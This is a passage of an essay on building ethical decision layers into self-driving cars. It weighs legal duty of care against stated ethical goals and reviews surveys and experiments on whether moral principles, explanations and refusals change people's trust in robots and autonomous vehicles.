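Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and his collaborators at Ford think the law already contains the answer. In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes says they started from Ford's policy of always following the law, and asked whether it applied to automated driving and when, if ever, a car could ethically break traffic law. Besides the traffic code, they looked at appeal court decisions and jury instructions. These describe what Gerdes calls a social contract among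 road users, developed over more than a century and centred on a duty of care to others.

On this view, a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist is fulfilling a legal duty that outweighs the rule against crossing it. Engineers therefore need neither a separate moral theory nor public agreement on a new formula.

The duty is hard to turn into a program. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) points out that "due care and attention" includes a duty to brake when necessary to prevent a collision, and a duty not to brake unnecessarily when braking may cause one. To choose between them, a car has to estimate the probability and severity of each possible collision, which is much the same calculation as Reed and colleagues want.

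British law also provides clearer exceptions for some rules than for others. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver who mounts the pavement to save a life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency has a defence. The speed-limit law that Reed and colleagues cite exempts emergency vehicles, but not an ordinary driver trying to avoid a crash. The driver might raise a more general defence in court, but an engineer cannot be sure beforehand that it would succeed.

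Collenette and colleagues reverse the relationship between law and ethics by suggesting that legal rules be treated as part of ethical reasoning. In their view, obeying the law is ethical, but other ethical considerations can sometimes matter more. This could lead to the same behaviour as Gerdes's approach, but the company could justify an exception by a moral reason that the law does not recognise, instead of having to justify it by the law.

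### What an engineer would have to build

| | Stated ethical goal | Legal duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the priorities | A formula published by government | Statutes, court decisions and jury instructions |
| What the engineer builds | A planner that scores the risks of each option with that formula | A planner that puts care for road users above the traffic code |
| What still needs a decision | The weights | How much care is reasonable |
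| What the company has to show after a crash | The car followed the formula | The car took the care that the law requires |

Both designs need accurate perception, risk estimates and a record of why the car broke a rule. For a stated goal, the engineer would also need a secure way to update the formula and to change it when the car crosses a border. For the duty of care, lawyers and engineers would have to turn past court judgments into constraints, and revise those constraints when courts decided new cases.

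The British draft is closer to the duty of care, because its standard is a careful and competent driver. Principle 6 also resembles an ethical goal, but without the formula that Reed and colleagues want. The draft does not explain how an engineer could use either the standard or principle 6 to justify an exception to principle 1. A manufacturer seeking authorisation would probably find it safest to program strict compliance and avoid streets where that causes trouble. The government could make exceptions easier to program by stating in principle 1 that a car may break a traffic rule when necessary to prevent serious injury, and by giving examples that assessors would accept.

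## What surveys and experiments show about trust

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a working ethical layer makes people trust a machine more. The closest experiments involve robots that state a moral rule, explain a decision or follow rules of politeness. Polite behaviour and clear explanations raised trust in some of these experiments, but stating a moral rule had no measurable effect.

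Most researchers who study public attitudes to AI ask for opinions instead of running experiments. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, 12.4 per cent used survey experiments, and only ten studies dealt with autonomous vehicles. Researchers also use "trust" to mean several things, from confidence that a machine works to confidence in the institution behind it, so two studies of trust may have measured different things.

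### A robot that states its principles

*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* reports the closest experiment, in which 410 adults watched a video of a humanlike robot called Ray stating the rule that guided its behaviour. Depending on the version they saw, Ray said it does whatever helps itself, helps others, is logical, is good, or is normal. They then watched seven short videos in which Ray described doing something morally mixed, such as breaking one promise to keep another, and rated how trustworthy Ray was.

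The version people heard accounted for about 0.8 per cent of the variation in their ratings, no more than would be expected by chance. About 59 per cent of participants said they trusted Ray, and this share did not differ significantly between versions either. Ray had no clear advantage when it claimed to do what is good rather than to look after itself.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 76 students in the same room as the robot and again found no significant effect on trust, but pandemic restrictions cut the study short. A study of 410 people in five groups can reliably detect an effect only if it explains at least about 3 per cent of the variation. With 76 people, the effect must explain at least about 14 per cent, so the second study is weak evidence against smaller effects.

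Every group also heard some rule, so the experiment does not compare a robot with principles to one without. When asked which rule Ray followed, a third of the people in the video study picked one they had not heard. Ray also only talked, and a robot whose principles visibly changed what it did might have made more of an impression.

People seem to care which principle a machine acts on. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) asked 524 people to judge a human or robot carer whose patient refused medicine. Participants found the carer's decision more acceptable if it respected the refusal than if it put the patient's health first. However, the study measured moral approval, and people can approve of a decision without trusting whoever made it.

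Effects on trust itself have been small. In *Effects of Assistive Robot Behavior on Impressions of Patient Psychological Attributes*, people read about robots that focused either on the person they were helping or on the task. In health care, the robot's focus did not affect trust. In weight loss, learning and job training, people trusted the person-centred robot slightly more, but the robot's focus explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in trust, and the effect was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for age and gender.

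*Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* included the comparison group that the Ray study lacked. Its robots followed zero, one or three politeness rules, and people trusted the robots with rules more than the robot without any. However, being polite is very different from deciding whom to protect in a collision. The robots also behaved differently from one another, so people may have liked being treated well and might have trusted a polite robot with no explicit rules just as much.

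### Explanations and refusals

Many designers expect an ethical layer to earn trust by giving reasons. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, using written conversations between a person and a robot that had gone shopping. The person wanted a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot could afford only one. It could have stolen the other, but its rule against stealing had priority over its rule to get everything the person wanted, so it bought the glasses and left the watch.

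The 89 participants saw one of three kinds of explanation. One named the rules in ordinary English and added that leaving with unpaid glasses would be worse than leaving without the watch. Another gave the same content in stilted wording close to the robot's internal logic. The third stated only that the alternative would have broken more important rules. Participants rated how much they trusted the robot to obey norms "in a principled way".

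The kind of explanation accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in trust, far more than Ray's stated rule did. People trusted the robot more with the clear explanation than with the stilted one (p = 0.004). They also trusted it more with the clear explanation than with the vague one, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the study does not establish that a full account of the rules earns more trust than a short assurance that rules exist. The robot followed the same rules in all three versions, so the study compared explanations rather than robots with and without ethics.

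An ethical layer will sometimes refuse an order or do something its user didn't want. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting computer game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained why, but it recovered better over the rest of the mission when the robot gave an explanation. A passenger whose car brakes hard for a pedestrian she has not seen might also be alarmed at first and somewhat reassured later.

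A robot may also lose one kind of trust and keep another. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a robot deliberately broke people's trust. Their moral trust in it fell significantly, but the change in their trust in its performance did not reach significance (p = 0.07). If people separate the two, an ethical layer could improve a car's moral reputation without persuading anyone that it drives well. But the study had usable data from only 14 people, and in the video study of Ray, the two kinds of trust rose and fell together so closely that the researchers merged them into one scale.

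Most of the evidence on explanations in self-driving cars comes from asking people to imagine riding in one. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) asked people where they would sit in a self-driving car that gave explanations and in one that did not. Of those who would change seats for the car with explanations, 83.3 per cent said they would feel relieved and relaxed in it. The figure excludes people who would have kept the same seat, and choosing a seat on a questionnaire involves no risk.

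### When people want a bus to break the rules

Other studies ask how a vehicle should behave, which matters for trust if people trust vehicles that behave as they would wish. In the Ethical Roads study, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, set out to learn what the British public would want in an ethical goal function. They ran an online survey in late 2022, recruited mainly through Facebook, and analysed 1,502 responses. People rated their agreement with statements about a self-driving city bus from 0 to 10:

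| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| The bus should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, for example by crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist riding at 14 mph. | 7.68 |
| The bus should break the rules to avoid a collision, for example by swerving across double white lines to avoid a pedestrian. | 7.32 |
| The bus should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian who steps out, even if that risks injuring passengers. | 6.96 |
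| If a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable, the bus should put its passengers first, even at the expense of other road users. | 5.23 |
| The bus should take more risks to make up lost time. | 3.39 |

About 41 per cent of respondents completely agreed that the bus should stay behind the cyclist, and 31 per cent completely agreed that it should swerve for the pedestrian. They accepted crossing the white lines for safety but not to save time. The experts interviewed by the Delft group took a similar position. This finding counts against the overtaking in the Delft simulation, where a car passed a cyclist because its driver had waited too long. However, the simulated cyclist was much slower, and people might be more willing to accept overtaking if the bus were stuck behind someone riding at walking pace.

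Survey respondents tended to favour breaking a rule to let an emergency vehicle pass. Reed and colleagues also held two workshops, with 15 people in all. Participants in one workshop discussed a bus that could move forward on a red light to let an ambulance through, and most wanted the bus to obey the law. One said it depended on how the risk to the people in the ambulance compared with the risk to those on the bus. The workshop was too small to outweigh the survey, but a bus company could not assume that passengers would approve of the exception.

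People's preferences may also conflict with the principles in an ethical layer. In another exercise, a dog ran in front of the bus while a moped followed too closely behind. One participant preferred to endanger the moped rider, because the rider was breaking the rules and the dog was not. The German guidelines require the opposite because they put human life above animal life. A bus that followed this participant's wishes might gain that person's trust without being more trustworthy.

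In the survey analysis, trust was the most important of eight factors. The researchers defined it as trust that manufacturers and regulators had done everything necessary to make the vehicles safe, which has little to do with how a bus chooses between actions. Some workshop participants cared a lot about who writes the rules. One wanted society to set the legal framework and would not trust one set by manufacturers, and others brought up Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests. Participants in the British government's workshops had similar doubts about manufacturers. An ethical layer may therefore earn more trust if a public body chooses its principles, even if the car drives the same way.

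### A cart with no highway code

People seem to want familiar traffic rules even where none apply. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 116 people in the United States and Canada about a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. Participants saw sketches of nine situations, which 57 of them were asked to imagine as pedestrians and 59 as passengers.

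In a corridor where everybody walked in the same direction, the pedestrians preferred the cart to keep left. Their most common reason was the road rule that faster vehicles use the left lane. The passengers had no clear preference between left and right, but both groups disliked the cart driving down the middle.

In another sketch, the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian who had other people on one side and pylons on the other. Most pedestrians said they would move aside, often because they felt uneasy with a cart behind them or feared it might hit them. Most passengers wanted the cart to wait, because they thought this was safest and that the cart should not rely on people getting out of its way. Waiting would prolong the situation that made pedestrians uneasy, a conflict that an ethical layer based on only one group's answers would miss.

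The participants were looking at drawings of a cart with a top speed of 9.5 mph, and nobody in the drawings was in mortal danger. Their answers are useful for choosing which side a cart should drive on, but they show little about whether people would trust it near a child.

### Passengers and everyone else

Passengers may be less considerate when lives are at stake. The best-known evidence is the 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, whose respondents admired cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others but preferred not to ride in them. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) reports that these respondents also opposed laws requiring such sacrifices and said the laws would make them less willing to buy a self-driving car.

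This finding is a problem for the claim that ethical principles will earn trust, because the same principle could reassure a pedestrian and put off a buyer. If self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, and enough buyers kept driving themselves, an ethical layer that saved more people in each crash could lead to more deaths overall. However, the finding concerns a choice that hardly any driver ever faces, and people who dislike the idea of a car that might sacrifice them may still take a robotaxi.

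The Ethical Roads survey found a milder conflict. On average, people wanted the bus to protect a pedestrian even at some risk to its passengers, but their answers were evenly spread on whether it should put passengers first in a collision with another vehicle. The survey statements mentioned injury or collision rather than certain death, and bus passengers do not buy the vehicle.

Chen, Zu and Song (2023) measured trust directly in *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust*. They recruited 200 people in China and classified them as utilitarian or as deontological, meaning that they judge actions by duties instead of results. Each person watched a video of a car that either stayed on course and hit five people or turned and hit one. Average trust in the four groups ranged from 2.99 to 3.80 out of 5.

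According to the abstract, trust was highest among utilitarian people who watched the car that did not turn. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the selfishness of such people, who may look after their own interests while wanting others to follow the rules. But a passage in their results reports the highest trust among utilitarian people who watched the utilitarian car, and the group sizes in the text and the table don't match. To check who was utilitarian, they asked whether people would secretly report a friend's mistake to win a position at work, and counted reporting as the utilitarian answer, which looks more like a test of ambition. The study is therefore poor evidence about which ethics people trust. It also had no car without ethics for comparison.

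### How the method changes the answer

The same situation can produce opposite judgements in text and on video. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked 457 ethicists to judge human drivers in everyday situations, such as a parent who is rushing a child to school and reaches a yellow light. Some read a description and others watched an animated clip. They rated how morally acceptable the driver's behaviour was from 1 to 10:

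| | Driver kept the traffic rule | Driver broke the traffic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.79 | 5.17 |
| Video | 4.94 | 3.28 |

Readers were more favourable to the drivers who broke the rule, while viewers were more favourable to those who kept it. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the driver, or noticed the violation less. The Ethical Roads results might therefore have been different if people had watched the bus swerve instead of reading about it. However, Cecchini and colleagues cite an earlier study of crash dilemmas that found no significant difference between text, video and virtual reality, so the effect may not extend to choices between lives.

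Meeting a machine in person can also affect trust. In *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, about 86 per cent of answers in the live experiment expressed trust, compared with 73 per cent in the video experiment.

Behaviour in traffic would be better evidence of trust than any rating. A pedestrian who waits for the car to stop completely before crossing has shown less trust than one who steps out as it slows, regardless of how they rate it.

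### Whether a ride changes people's minds

People with the most experience of self-driving cars tend to be more favourable to them, but experience may not be the cause. In *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bedekar (2025) analysed a survey of more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing the cars. Among car owners, those most familiar with the technology rated its safety at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and those not at all familiar with it gave it 2.8. People who like the technology are also more likely to read about it. The city collected the answers in 2021, so they don't show what people think now that robotaxis are common in several American cities.

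*Evaluating the acceptance of autonomous vehicles in the future* (2023) surveyed people who had taken a demonstration ride. Of these, 78 per cent said they had expected it to go well, and all of them said afterwards that it had. The percentages would fit a group of only 27 riders. The riders had all agreed to take the ride, and the survey had no comparison group of similar people who had not. The result suggests that a pleasant ride is reassuring, but it does not measure how much trust a ride adds or how long that trust lasts.

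In interviews for *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024), nearly all of the 41 participants said they didn't trust self-driving cars enough to want one. They said repeated good experiences would help them trust one. Many also wanted explanations, especially of what the car could see, how it would behave in particular situations and when they could rely on it. These explanations are mostly about the car's competence. Participants' most common worry was whether the car could drive safely and reliably.

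Waymo's passengers are the best current evidence about use, but they chose to ride, and some may value the convenience more than they trust the car. A better study would survey first-time passengers before and after their ride, and compare them with people who had booked a ride but not yet taken it. It would also have to include pedestrians, who meet the cars without choosing to.

### Trust that a system does not deserve

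Even if an ethical layer did increase trust, this would not always be good. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, warn that people who trust a system too much may use it in situations it cannot handle. For example, a driver might fall asleep when she needs to be ready to take over from the car.

People trusted the shopping robot more when its explanations were clear, even though its decisions stayed the same. A manufacturer could therefore gain trust by improving a robot's explanations without improving its decisions. Explanations meant to repair trust after a refusal carry the same risk, because a well-worded one might restore trust in a robot that was wrong to refuse.

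An ethical label alone may be less dangerous, since Ray's claim to do what is good did not make people trust it more. But character strongly influenced the ethicists in the traffic study. Those who watched the videos gave virtuous drivers an average rating of 5.97 and vicious ones 2.25. If people came to see a car as having good character, perhaps after years of advertising, they might excuse mistakes that they would condemn in another car. Ray was an unfamiliar robot that gave one short speech, so its results are weak evidence about this possibility.

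Researchers could guard against this by checking what people understand as well as how they feel. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), participants read a robot's judgement about one moral dilemma and then predicted its judgement about another. A regulator could test a car the same way. If an explanation raises people's trust but they still cannot predict what the car will do, they trust it more without understanding it better. The smart home that would not evacuate at night would fail this test, because almost anyone who read its principles would expect it to turn on the lights and get everybody out.
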